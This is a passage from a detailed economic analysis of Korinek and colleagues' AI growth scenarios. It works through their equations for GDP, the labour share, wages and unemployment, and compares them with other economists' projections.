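Economists disagree about the right elasticity. The value of 0.5 traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that estimates range from below one to above one. They also apply 0.5 to two versions of the same task, which makes an AI's contract review and a lawyer's as hard to substitute for each other as contract review and bricklaying. This is odd, since a client who can get an equally good review for half the price has little reason to keep buying the expensive one. The assumption does little harm here only because they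 choose the diffusion rate themselves instead of deriving it from prices.

### How 3 percent more TFP becomes 8 percent more GDP

The paper gives an approximate equation for output, which readers can work through by hand:

GDP gain ≈ D·a + (1 − ρ)·ψ·D − (1 − σ)·ψ·D·a − σ·(0.4 / 0.6)·R

Here D is AI's share of all labour tasks, a is the gain per task, ψ is the automation share, ρ is reinstatement and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The capital share is 0.4, the labour share is 0.6, and R is the rise in the price of using capital. The next table shows each term multiplied by 100, so small values are close to percentages.

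| Term | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper work: D·a | 1.2 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| Work that moves from people to capital: (1 − ρ)·ψ·D | 1.0 | 6.8 | 27.0 |
| Lower spending on automated work: −(1 − σ)·ψ·D·a | −0.3 | −2.0 | −10.8 |
| Dearer capital: −σ·(0.4 / 0.6)·R | −0.3 | −1.5 | −5.6 |
| Sum, before rounding | 1.6 | 8.6 | 34.6 |
| The same as a percentage | 1.7% | 9.0% | 41% |
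| Published result | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

The 5.4 in the substantial column is the TFP gain of 3.2 divided by labour's 60 percent share of income. Dividing by the labour share accounts for the investment that normally follows a rise in productivity, as firms buy more equipment until the capital stock has grown in proportion to output.

The 6.8 percent figure is less familiar. If AI can do a clerk's work at exactly the clerk's cost, replacing the clerk doesn't change TFP. But once the clerk finds another job, the economy has the output of that job as well as the clerk's old output, which now comes from computers. Output is higher because the economy has more capital and the same number of workers. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of tasks and automates three quarters of them, which is 9 percent of all tasks. New tasks for workers offset a quarter of that, leaving 6.75 percent,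 or about 6.8.

Both negative terms reduce the amount of capital the economy uses. Automated work has become cheaper, and with an elasticity of 0.5 people spend less on it, so it needs less equipment. Demand for equipment also raises the price of using capital by about 4.6 percent, under the authors' assumption about how readily investors will supply more.

Ordinary growth accounting gives much the same answer. The capital stock in the substantial scenario ends 13.8 percent above its no-AI path. Capital's share of income averages about 42 percent, so the extra capital adds about 5.4 points to GDP. TFP adds 3 points, and slightly higher unemployment subtracts half a point. The total is about 8 points in logarithms, which matches the published 8.3 percent.

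This has the odd result that automation raises GDP in the model even when it saves nothing, while new tasks for workers lower it. If AI only assisted workers in the substantial scenario and automated none of their tasks, the equation would give a GDP gain of about 5 percent instead of 9. The extreme scenario gets part of its growth from the same assumptions that hurt workers, a 90 percent automation share and no new tasks. In practice, new tasks usually appear because someone finds them worth paying for, and a nurse who starts checking an AI's triage decisions presumably adds something. Korinek and colleagues deliberately leave such benefits out of output, so their equations probably understate how useful new tasks are.

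The extra capital also has to be replaced as it wears out. At the model's depreciation rate of 5 percent a year, replacement accounts for about 2.4 points of the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent and nearly 10 points of the extreme scenario's 32 percent. The model uses the same rate for computers as for other capital, but computers lose value much faster than that, so the true cost would probably be higher.

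### Why the equation overshoots in the extreme scenario

The approximate equation comes close to the published results for the modest and substantial scenarios, but for the extreme scenario it gives 41 percent, almost 9 points above the published result. The gap is not caused by using an approximation meant for small changes, because the paper's exact solution for an economy in which everyone has a job and can change occupation freely gives a slightly larger gain, about 43 percent, with the extreme inputs.

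The labour market accounts for the difference. For GDP to rise by 43 percent, employment outside the cognitive occupations would have to grow by 39 percent, because those jobs are the weak links. The published figures imply that this employment grows by only about 14 percent by 2030. A displaced accountant can't become an electrician in a few months, and many displaced workers are still looking for a job when the scenario ends.

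One of the paper's variants shows how much of the loss comes from unemployment. In it, pay in cognitive jobs falls far enough to keep people employed, unemployment is 3.1 percent, and GDP is 36.6 percent above the no-AI path. So having too many people in cognitive jobs lowers GDP by about 7 points even when almost everybody is working, and the layoffs in the main version lower it by another 4.

The disputed elasticity of substitution makes a moderate difference to GDP, far less than the assumptions about how much work AI does. In the extreme scenario, with full employment and free movement, GDP would rise by 40 percent if the elasticity were zero and by about 50 percent if it were one.

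### The path from 2026 to 2030

Affected tasks and diffusion both follow S-shaped curves, as the use of new technologies often has. They rise slowly at first, then faster, and level off near a ceiling:

value at time t = ceiling / (1 + e^(−speed × (t − midpoint)))

The curve for what AI can affect has a ceiling of 62.4 percent of labour tasks, and the curve for how often people use it has a ceiling of 100 percent. Each curve passes through a value set for mid-2026 and another set for the start of 2030, and only one curve of this shape fits both. Multiplying the two curves gives AI's share of all labour tasks at any date in between.

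| AI's share of labour tasks | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| January 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| January 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

Most of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, though Korinek and colleagues' "almost all" is a little strong. With the shares for January 2028, the output equation gives a GDP about 1 percent above its no-AI path in the modest scenario, 3 percent in the substantial and 8 percent in the extreme, before allowing for unemployment. Growth during 2027 would be roughly 2.3, 3.3 and 7 percent respectively.

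Anthropic's economists expect to learn in the next year or two which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). That seems right for the extreme path, since growth of even 6 percent in 2027 would be hard to miss. The modest and substantial paths would be much harder to tell apart by then. A one-point difference in a single year's growth is well within the economy's normal variation, so GDP alone might not distinguish them until 2029.

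The S-curves also explain why the extreme scenario's headline growth rate is so high. AI's share of tasks rises by 13 percentage points in 2029 alone, nearly half of the whole increase since mid-2026. GDP grows by 15.4 percent in that year, against an average of about 7 percent a year over the two and a half years before it. (The paper measures growth in logarithms. As an ordinary percentage, the final year's growth would be 16.6 percent.)

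Anthropic's public guide converts the final growth rate into a doubling time of 4.5 years. The economy would double that fast only if growth stayed at its 2029 pace. If the model's curves are extended past 2030, growth stays near its peak for about another year and then falls, because AI has already taken over much of the cognitive work and can't do physical work. To keep growing at 15 percent, the economy would need capable robots or a continuing surge of new ideas.

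### Why faster research adds so little

The model includes new ideas, but they barely affect the results. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. It is 0.2 percent larger in the substantial scenario and 0.07 percent larger in the modest one. Korinek and colleagues call this finding surprising.

In the model, AI raises research only by raising GDP, because the economy spends a given share of GDP on research whether or not there is AI. That share is 3.5 percent in 2024 and about 4.1 percent in 2030. If AI makes GDP 32 percent higher, research spending is also 32 percent higher, and ideas accumulate about a third faster than they otherwise would. Since the normal pace is only 1.67 percent a year, this adds about half a percentage point. The increase reaches that size only at the very end, when GDP has already risen. Over the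 last twelve months of the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent.

Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, an effect based on earlier measurements of research productivity. Even if research stayed 32 percent higher forever, the stock of ideas would end up only about 10 percent larger, and getting there would take decades.

The weak point is the link between research and GDP. The model assumes that AI helps a laboratory only as much as it helps the economy as a whole, where it does 30 percent of labour tasks in the extreme scenario. But much of research is cognitive work, and AI does 48 percent of cognitive work in that scenario. The authors reply that physical tasks hold research back, and experiments do take time however quickly someone can plan them. But if AI doubled the economy's total research effort from mid-2026 on, the same equations would make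 the stock of ideas about 5 percent larger by 2030. A tenfold increase would make it about 35 percent larger, which would rival all the other gains in the extreme scenario. So the claim that research adds less than 1 percent depends on AI not multiplying research effort, which the authors assume but don't show.

Their model also has no loop from new ideas back to better AI. Research makes everything people do more productive, but it doesn't let AI take on new tasks or do its existing ones more cheaply. According to Anthropic's guide, the extreme scenario would likely require AI that improves itself, but the model has no equation for this. Korinek and colleagues write that self-improvement can be thought of as built into the gain per task, which is an input they chose. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development therefore has to decide how far it will get by 2030 and set the input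 to match. Korinek and colleagues say that their innovation effects are probably a lower bound, and that their model can't produce the runaway growth found in some models with such a loop. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the more drastic case in which machines can do essentially all work, including making more machines.

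## Why the labour share falls, and what happens to wages and jobs

AI raises GDP in all three scenarios, but most of the gain goes to owners of capital, mainly because AI takes over tasks that employers used to pay people to do. Workers get a bit under a quarter of the extra GDP in the modest scenario, about a tenth in the substantial scenario and about a hundredth in the extreme one.

### How pay turns into capital income

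Korinek and colleagues give an approximate equation for the labour share, with the same symbols as their equation for output:

change in labour share ≈ −(1 − ρ)·ψ·D + (1 − σ)·ψ·D·a − (1 − σ)·(0.4 / 0.6)·R

D is again AI's share of labour tasks, ψ the automation share, ρ reinstatement, a the gain per task, σ the elasticity of substitution and R the rise in the price of capital. The result is a proportional change in the labour share, so −0.06 would take the share from 60 percent to a little over 56 percent.

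The three terms are easier to follow in dollars. Suppose $60 of every $100 of income is pay. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of labour's tasks and automates three quarters of those, which is 9 percent of labour's tasks. People used to earn $5.40 for that work, and they lose all of it even if AI does the work for only slightly less than they would. New tasks bring back a quarter of the $5.40, so labour is down $4.05.

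Weak links then offset some of the loss. The automated tasks now cost 36 percent less, so with an elasticity of 0.5, total spending on them falls by about 20 percent, from $5.40 to $4.31. The other $1.09 goes to tasks that people still do, which are now relatively more expensive.

A higher price for capital offsets most of that. Automation increases the demand for machines and computing, which raises the price of using capital by about 4.6 percent. Firms can respond by using only a little less of it, so capital's income grows by about another 2 percent, from just under $43 to just under $44. That leaves about $56.10 for labour.

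| Points of national income | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share without AI | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Automated tasks, less new tasks | −0.6 | −4.1 | −16.2 |
| Weak links | +0.2 | +1.1 | +5.3 |
| Dearer capital | −0.2 | −0.9 | −3.9 |
| Labour share in 2030 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

The table uses the paper's exact equation, which matters mostly for the extreme scenario. Nearly all of the fall in the labour share comes from automation. In the substantial scenario, it would be about 59.7 percent if AI only assisted workers.

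The disputed elasticity of substitution hardly affects the result, because it governs both the weak-link effect and the dearer-capital effect, which push the labour share in opposite directions. With full employment and free movement between occupations, the model's equations give a labour share of about 44 or 45 percent in the extreme scenario for any elasticity between zero and one. Korinek and colleagues mention an omission that could matter more. In their model, AI doesn't speed up progress in the tasks that machines already did before 2024. If it did, that machine work would become cheaper, which would help to sustain the labour share.

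### How far the share can fall before workers lose

Labour income is the labour share multiplied by GDP. In the extreme scenario, workers get 45 percent of a GDP that is 1.32 times as large as it would be without AI. Their income is therefore about 60 percent of no-AI GDP (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), which is about what they would have received anyway. In the paper's more exact calculation, total labour income is 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI, and capital income is 81 percent higher.

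In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, published on Marginal Revolution in September 2026, the economist Alex Tabarrok worked out a general rule for how far the labour share can fall before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI. Suppose GDP per person would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and labour starts with 60 percent of GDP. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, GDP is about 34 percent larger after ten years than it would have been, and the labour share can fall to 45 percent before workers lose income. At 10 percent growth, it can fall to 28 percent.

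Tabarrok then estimates the transfer that would keep labour's total income on its no-AI path under three views of AI.

| View | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does little, after Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three quarters of labour income, after Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

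In the last row, labour gets less than a quarter of GDP, but the economy has grown so much that a transfer of about 5 percent would be enough. Tabarrok points out that US federal payroll taxes alone are about 6 percent of GDP, so a government could make much of this transfer by taxing consumption instead of pay.

The ten-year period matters because growth takes time to compound, and the labour share might fall sooner. After three and a half years of 10 percent growth, the break-even share is still about 46 percent. If the labour share had dropped to 28 percent by then, workers would be far behind for most of the decade, though they would catch up by the end.

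In all of Anthropic's scenarios, the labour share ends close to the break-even point, below which workers as a group would start to lose. The projected share is 59.4 percent against a break-even point of 59.1 in the modest scenario, 56.1 against 55.4 in the substantial, and 45.2 against 45.3 in the extreme. A small change in the assumptions can therefore change whether workers gain or lose.

### How quickly the economy can add capital

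One such assumption is the capital supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which the capital stock rises when the return to capital rises by 1 percent. (The model measures the return before depreciation, so here it is the same as the price of using capital.) It affects wages because workers and owners of capital split the productivity gain:

change in average wage ≈ D·a − (0.4 / 0.6)·R

In the substantial scenario, AI's cost savings would raise the average wage by 5.4 percent if capital cost no more than before. More expensive capital reduces that gain by about 3 percentage points, to 2.4 percent, which is close to the published 2.1 percent. In standard theory, workers eventually get the whole gain because people can always build more machines, but they may not have built enough by 2030.

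Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 3 and also report results for other values.

| Capital supply elasticity | 1 | 3 (main) | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP against the no-AI path | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Substantial: average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Substantial: labour share | 55.1% | 56.1% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| Extreme: GDP against the no-AI path | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
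| Extreme: average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Extreme: labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

At an elasticity of 1, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent below the no-AI path instead of 9.7 percent above it. The wage would then be about 4 percent below its mid-2026 level, in an economy a fifth larger than without AI. With full employment, the model's equations imply that the average wage equals its no-AI level at an elasticity of about 1.7 in the substantial scenario and 2 in the extreme one.

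The choice of 3 therefore needs a good justification. That value is half the long-run value in a 2022 model by Ben Moll and two co-authors, in which economies take decades to adjust. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They reason that much of the new capital will be computing, which investors around the world can finance and builders can finish in a year or two.

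This is hard to accept in the extreme scenario, where capital ends up 56 percent above its no-AI path. Since the capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output, the extra capital comes to roughly two years of GDP, or $66 trillion. The economy would have to add it in three and a half years, on top of ordinary investment, and it equals about half of US output over that period. The substantial scenario needs about $16 trillion. Computers wear out quickly, so the real economy might need a smaller stock and replace it more often, but the model includes no check on whether anyone could save or lend this much. Over so short a period, an elasticity of 1 looks at least as plausible as 3.

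The model may also understate the return savers would demand. Korinek and colleagues note that the model doesn't connect the return on capital to economic growth, and that adding this connection could raise the return substantially. Workers would then get less, according to the wage equation.

### What compensation would cost

Large shifts in income between workers can leave total labour income almost unchanged. In the extreme scenario, the combined pay of cognitive occupations is 31 percent below its no-AI path, because 21.5 percent fewer people work in them and those who remain earn 11.5 percent less. Combined pay in all other occupations is higher by nearly the same amount. By Tabarrok's measure, no transfer is necessary, because labour as a whole earns about what it would have without AI. But the government would have to transfer about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers to keep their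 income at its no-AI level, which is roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers of that size in response to new technology.

In a footnote, they describe a case that is worse for workers, with a much smaller GDP gain. AI's reach, use and gain per task are the same as in the substantial scenario, but AI automates 90 percent of the work it does, no new tasks appear, changing occupation is as hard as in the extreme scenario, and the capital supply elasticity is 1. GDP is 7.2 percent above its no-AI path, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP, or about 7 percent of workers' pay. AI takes over a lot of work but lowers its cost only moderately, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call so-so automation.

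Compensating cognitive workers in this case would take a transfer equal to 84 percent of the GDP gain. Korinek and colleagues conclude that this would consume most of the gains, which is misleading because the 7.2 percent GDP gain is already net of cognitive workers' losses. Owners of capital and other workers together gain about 13 percent of no-AI GDP. They would have to hand over a little less than half of that, and would still be ahead by 7.2 percent. In the extreme scenario they would hand over about a quarter of their gains. The winners could afford either transfer, but in the footnote's case they would have to give up nearly twice the share of their gains, which is presumably harder to get through a legislature.

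### How lost tasks become unemployment

In the model, unemployment rises because pay in cognitive jobs falls slowly and people find it hard to change occupation. If they could switch overnight, workers who lost cognitive jobs would move to other occupations, where jobs would grow, and automation would cause no unemployment.

Each month, employers in the model compare the number of cognitive workers they have with the number they want at current pay. They first reduce any excess by not replacing people who quit, normally about 0.6 percent of staff a month, and then lay off anyone still surplus. People quit less often when jobs are scarce, so quits then remove less of the excess.

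People who lose cognitive jobs look for work in both groups of occupations, but their search is less effective outside cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues estimate from US survey data for 2010–19 that it is 17 percent as effective as the search of someone already in that line of work. They use this figure in the modest scenario and lower it to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one. At 4 percent, 25 laid-off office workers add as much competition for construction jobs as one unemployed builder.

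The 8 percent figure has some support in the data. Among unemployed people who find a job, 28 percent of sales and office workers take one outside the cognitive occupations, but only 10 percent of managers and professionals do, which would imply a figure of about 9 percent. The 4 percent figure is a guess about what happens when a large part of a group searches at once. Employers in the growing occupations also need time to recruit. Each month they advertise a tenth of their unfilled jobs in the modest scenario, a quarter in the substantial scenario and half in the extreme scenario, so on this point the extreme scenario is the most favourable to job seekers.

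In the substantial scenario, about 2.5 percent of all workers are displaced from cognitive work by 2030. In Anthropic's public guide, 1.8 percent of all workers have moved to other occupations and 0.7 percent still need to. In the extreme scenario, the growing occupations can't absorb displaced workers fast enough, and 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Unemployment among other workers falls, so the overall rate is lower, at 11.9 percent. By comparison, the annual unemployment rate peaked at just under 10 percent after the global financial crisis.

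The model makes optimistic assumptions about workers who change occupations. An accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, with no loss for abandoned skills or seniority. The model also keeps the labour force fixed, so nobody stops looking for work or retires early. In reality some people would, which would lower the unemployment rate without anyone finding a job.

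### Lower pay or fewer jobs

When demand for cognitive work falls, the workers who do it can lose pay or lose their jobs. The balance in the model depends on how quickly pay falls to the level at which everyone would keep a job. A wage-rigidity number sets this speed. It is the fraction of the gap between current pay and that level that remains after a year. At 0, pay adjusts at once, and at 0.9, closing half the gap takes about seven years. The main results use 0.5.

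| Extreme scenario, wage rigidity | 0 | 0.5 (main) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage against the no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| All other wages | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |
| Average wage | +1.6% | +9.7% | +11.1% | +11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |

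The evidence supports a range of values for wage rigidity. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, which suggests a rigidity of about 0.9. But new hires' pay moves almost one for one with productivity, and workers who lose a job and find another often accept 10 to 20 percent less. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 because wages have fallen in past crises. Pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and inflation reduced real wages by several percent in 2021–23.

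The average wage is a poor guide to workers' welfare here, because it covers only people who have jobs. It rises as pay becomes more rigid, because more of the cognitive workers whose pay would have fallen are out of work and so aren't counted. Total labour income falls as pay becomes more rigid, from about 2 percent above the no-AI path when pay adjusts at once to about 1 percent below it at a rigidity of 0.9.

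### Anthropic's public claims about wages

Anthropic's guide says that "average wages rise" across the three scenarios. This is true of the main results, but the guide omits a test with a capital supply elasticity of 1, in which the average wage is below the no-AI path in both the substantial and extreme scenarios. The 9.7 percent rise in the extreme scenario also applies only to people in work. Averaged over the whole labour force, the rise is 0.5 percent. The guide does acknowledge that total labour income barely changes in that scenario.

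The guide says that wages "remain flat or rise" in scenarios with growth up to about twice the normal rate. "Flat" here means level with the no-AI path, on which real pay grows by 1.67 percent a year. The guide's statement that cognitive workers' wages "don't rise" in the substantial scenario makes it sound worse than it is, since they would earn nearly 6 percent more in 2030 than in mid-2026. Even with an elasticity of 1, the average wage in that scenario would be about 4 percent higher than in mid-2026. The claim that wages stay flat or rise therefore holds against today's pay, but whether it holds against what people would have earned without AI depends on how quickly investors supply capital.

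The guide also says that labour's share can fall "even when wages for all workers rise substantially". That is possible in principle, but it doesn't happen in any of the three scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI raises everyone's pay by about 1 percent or less, and in the other two it lowers wages for cognitive work.

### Lost wages and lost spending

Nolan objects that the model ignores whether anyone can buy the extra output. This objection applies to the extreme scenario even though total labour income doesn't fall, so workers as a group could buy as much as they would have without AI. The economy produces a third more, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital, who tend to spend less of each dollar than workers do.

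In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers a simple case where workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20. If AI cuts the labour share from 60 to 5 percent, GDP falls by nearly half, even though the economy could produce far more than before. With the extreme scenario's labour share of 45 percent, the same formula gives a fall of about 17 percent. But this version leaves out investment, and in practice much of what owners save would pay for new machines and buildings. Imas adds investment in a second version, where output can still collapse if interest rates can't fall far enough. He concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, though weak demand could keep growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

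*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why companies might keep replacing workers with AI even when the layoffs ruin their own markets. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but most of the spending that the worker gives up would have gone to its competitors. In an example with many competing firms, where AI costs 30 percent of a worker's wage, each firm knowingly automates twice as much as would be best for all of them together. The result assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, but relaxing this assumption doesn't entirely remove the problem.

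The best reply on Anthropic's behalf is that investment can support demand. Albrecht argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres adds to demand, and that GDP can't rise while every kind of spending falls. The extreme scenario requires so much investment that until 2030 the economy would be more likely to run short of savings than of spending. This reply holds only while companies keep building, which they will do only if they expect customers.

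A central bank could also cut interest rates to replace the missing spending. In the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), automation causes a slump if policy doesn't react, and a boom if the central bank keeps everyone employed. But the boom brings inflation at first. Real wages have to fall, and because employers rarely cut pay in dollars, they fall through higher prices. Once the investment boom has passed, workers' weak spending may require interest rates below zero, which the central bank can't deliver.

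Lower interest rates are also poorly suited to the unemployment in the extreme scenario, where accountants are out of work while builders are scarce. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) models an economy in which AI affects only one of two sectors. Cheaper borrowing raises spending in both, so it helps workers in the affected sector only by pushing up prices in the other. Restoring full employment takes a rate cut of 3.34 percentage points if AI automates work, compared with 1.48 points if it assists workers and has the same effect on output. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook similarly said in February 2026 that rate cuts may not be able to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation, and that education and workforce policies may be better suited (*Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook,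 2026). Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or lower labour taxes, which make workers cheaper to hire and leave them with more to spend.

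## What other economists' models project

Many economists model AI task by task, much as Korinek and colleagues do. Their projections range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year to growth that becomes infinite within decades. Some of the spread comes from their input values, and most of the rest comes from whether their equations let AI speed up research and thereby its own development.

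### One formula, different inputs

In 2024 Acemoglu used the formula based on Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI would add to US TFP over ten years. That same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own inputs into the formula and got an estimate ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares both estimates with Anthropic's scenarios.

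| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Anthropic: modest / substantial / extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 20 / 30 / 50% |
| Part of those on which AI pays, or on which people use it | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 20 / 40 / 60% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 26 / 36 / 55% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 10 | 0.7 / 3.1 / 13.4% by 2030 |
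| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 10 | 0.12 / 0.51 / 2.10 |

Acemoglu's total is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066. (Anthropic's formula uses logarithms for the cost saving, so the percentages in the last column don't multiply out exactly.)

The share of tasks AI can affect explains more of the gap than any other input. Using Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent for that share would by itself triple Acemoglu's result to 2 percent. Using only their figure for profitable use would raise his result to 1.4 percent, and using only their cost saving would raise it to 1 percent. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of work that AI does, which is 4.6 percent for Acemoglu and 30 percent for Aghion and Bunel. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about four fifths of the disagreement, so the amount AI saves on each task matters much less.

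In Anthropic's modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of labour's tasks by 2030, at a saving of 26 percent. This is close to Acemoglu's calculation, which spans a decade. In Aghion and Bunel's model, AI does as much work as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but the savings are smaller and the change takes longer.

Acemoglu's GDP estimate, which MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, is higher than his TFP estimate because firms invest more when productivity rises. People often confuse these totals with annual rates. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) makes this mistake when it reports a 25-fold difference between a TFP gain of 0.71 percent, from an earlier draft of Acemoglu's paper, and growth of 18 percent in one of Korinek's earlier scenarios. The 0.71 percent is a ten-year total and the 18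 percent is growth in one year, so the annual difference is more than 200-fold.

Acemoglu also expects AI to save less on hard tasks than on easy ones, which further lowers his estimate of the TFP gain. AI Frontiers explains that easy tasks, such as putting a dataset into a standard format, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Finding the cause of a patient's cough is hard because the right answer depends on context and may not be obvious even afterwards. On such tasks, Acemoglu expects AI at best to imitate an average person. His estimate that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks covers both kinds, but it looks too low for a whole decade. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could already affect 14 percent of labour's tasks in mid-2026, so its reach would have to almost stop growing to stay within 20 percent. Acemoglu's estimate that AI will be profitable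 to use on 23 percent of the tasks it can affect is easier to defend, since people currently use AI on only about a tenth of that work.

The OECD's 2024 and 2025 estimates have AI adding only about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, according to AI Frontiers, because regulation, licensing and liability slow its use. Goldman Sachs, which in 2023 projected 1.5 points, expects investors to pay for whatever works and obstacles to adoption to give way. Korinek and colleagues describe the OECD figures as similar in size to their modest scenario. They put Goldman's forecast, Aghion and Bunel's, and a 2025 estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, near their substantial one. These comparisons are rough because the estimates cover different periods. Half a point a year would add up to about 3 percent over six years, nearly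 twice the modest scenario's GDP gain.

### Unlimited software

Charles Jones, who co-wrote Anthropic's paper, also co-wrote one that projects much slower growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that GDP would rise by about 2 percent or less if AI gave everyone unlimited software, because production would still need other inputs, such as nurses and beds in a hospital.

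They calculate the gain from the share of GDP that becomes unlimited, s, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP.

| Elasticity of substitution | GDP gain, unlimited software | GDP gain, unlimited cognitive labour |
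|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 (Anthropic's paper) | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 or more, no task is essential and the gain is infinite. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 because studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks must be even lower. They also cite the falling share of income that goes to computers.

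The formula assumes "no other changes", so the people who used to do the cognitive work do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining jobs, doubling the number of people working there, the same production function would give a gain of about 48 percent instead of 19, even without any extra machines or buildings. This is also why Anthropic's extreme scenario can have a GDP gain of 32 percent even though AI does less than half of cognitive work, and does it at a cost. For software, the assumption hardly matters, because so few people would need to move. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that free software alone would not transform the economy, but its figure for all cognitive labour is much too low for any economy in which displaced workers find new jobs.

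### Why growth speeds up slowly

Jones and Tonetti base their projections on a reconstruction of past automation. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks also grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. If machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950, TFP growth since then would have been at least 87 percent lower.

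The weakest part of this reconstruction is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti got this share by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate when each was automated. If automation was half as fast as those estimates imply, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The projections add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and research improves machines until it becomes worthwhile to automate more. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two speeds of improvement. In one, machines improve as they have in private business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite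 before 2060. (No real economy can do that, so an infinite result means that the equations have stopped being usable.)

The loop makes growth explode if a 1 percent increase in research eventually raises output by more than 1 percent. Research spending rises in line with output, so each increase in research then leads to a larger one. At the faster speed, a 1 percent increase in research eventually raises output by about 2 percent. At the historical speed, it raises output by about 0.95 percent, so each increase is slightly smaller than the last and growth eventually settles at a steady rate.

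The historical value of 0.95 is so close to 1 that a small error in the inputs would change the conclusion. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, the loop is strong enough once machines take over more than about 1.75 percent of people's remaining tasks each year, and the historical rate is 1.7 percent. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, AI takes over about 8 percent of labour's tasks in three and a half years. The two papers count tasks differently, so the comparison is loose, but if automation continued at that pace for decades, growth would explode in Jones's other model.

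Large gains would still take a long time, because they come only after most of the weak links, the tasks that limit output, are gone. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

People who expect faster growth mostly dispute how soon it will come. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. The fastest case it cites from Jones and Tonetti has growth of 13 percent by then. Jones and Tonetti warn that their figures, which have changed between drafts, are preliminary. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces the disagreement mainly to weak links, which economists treat as a serious limit on growth.

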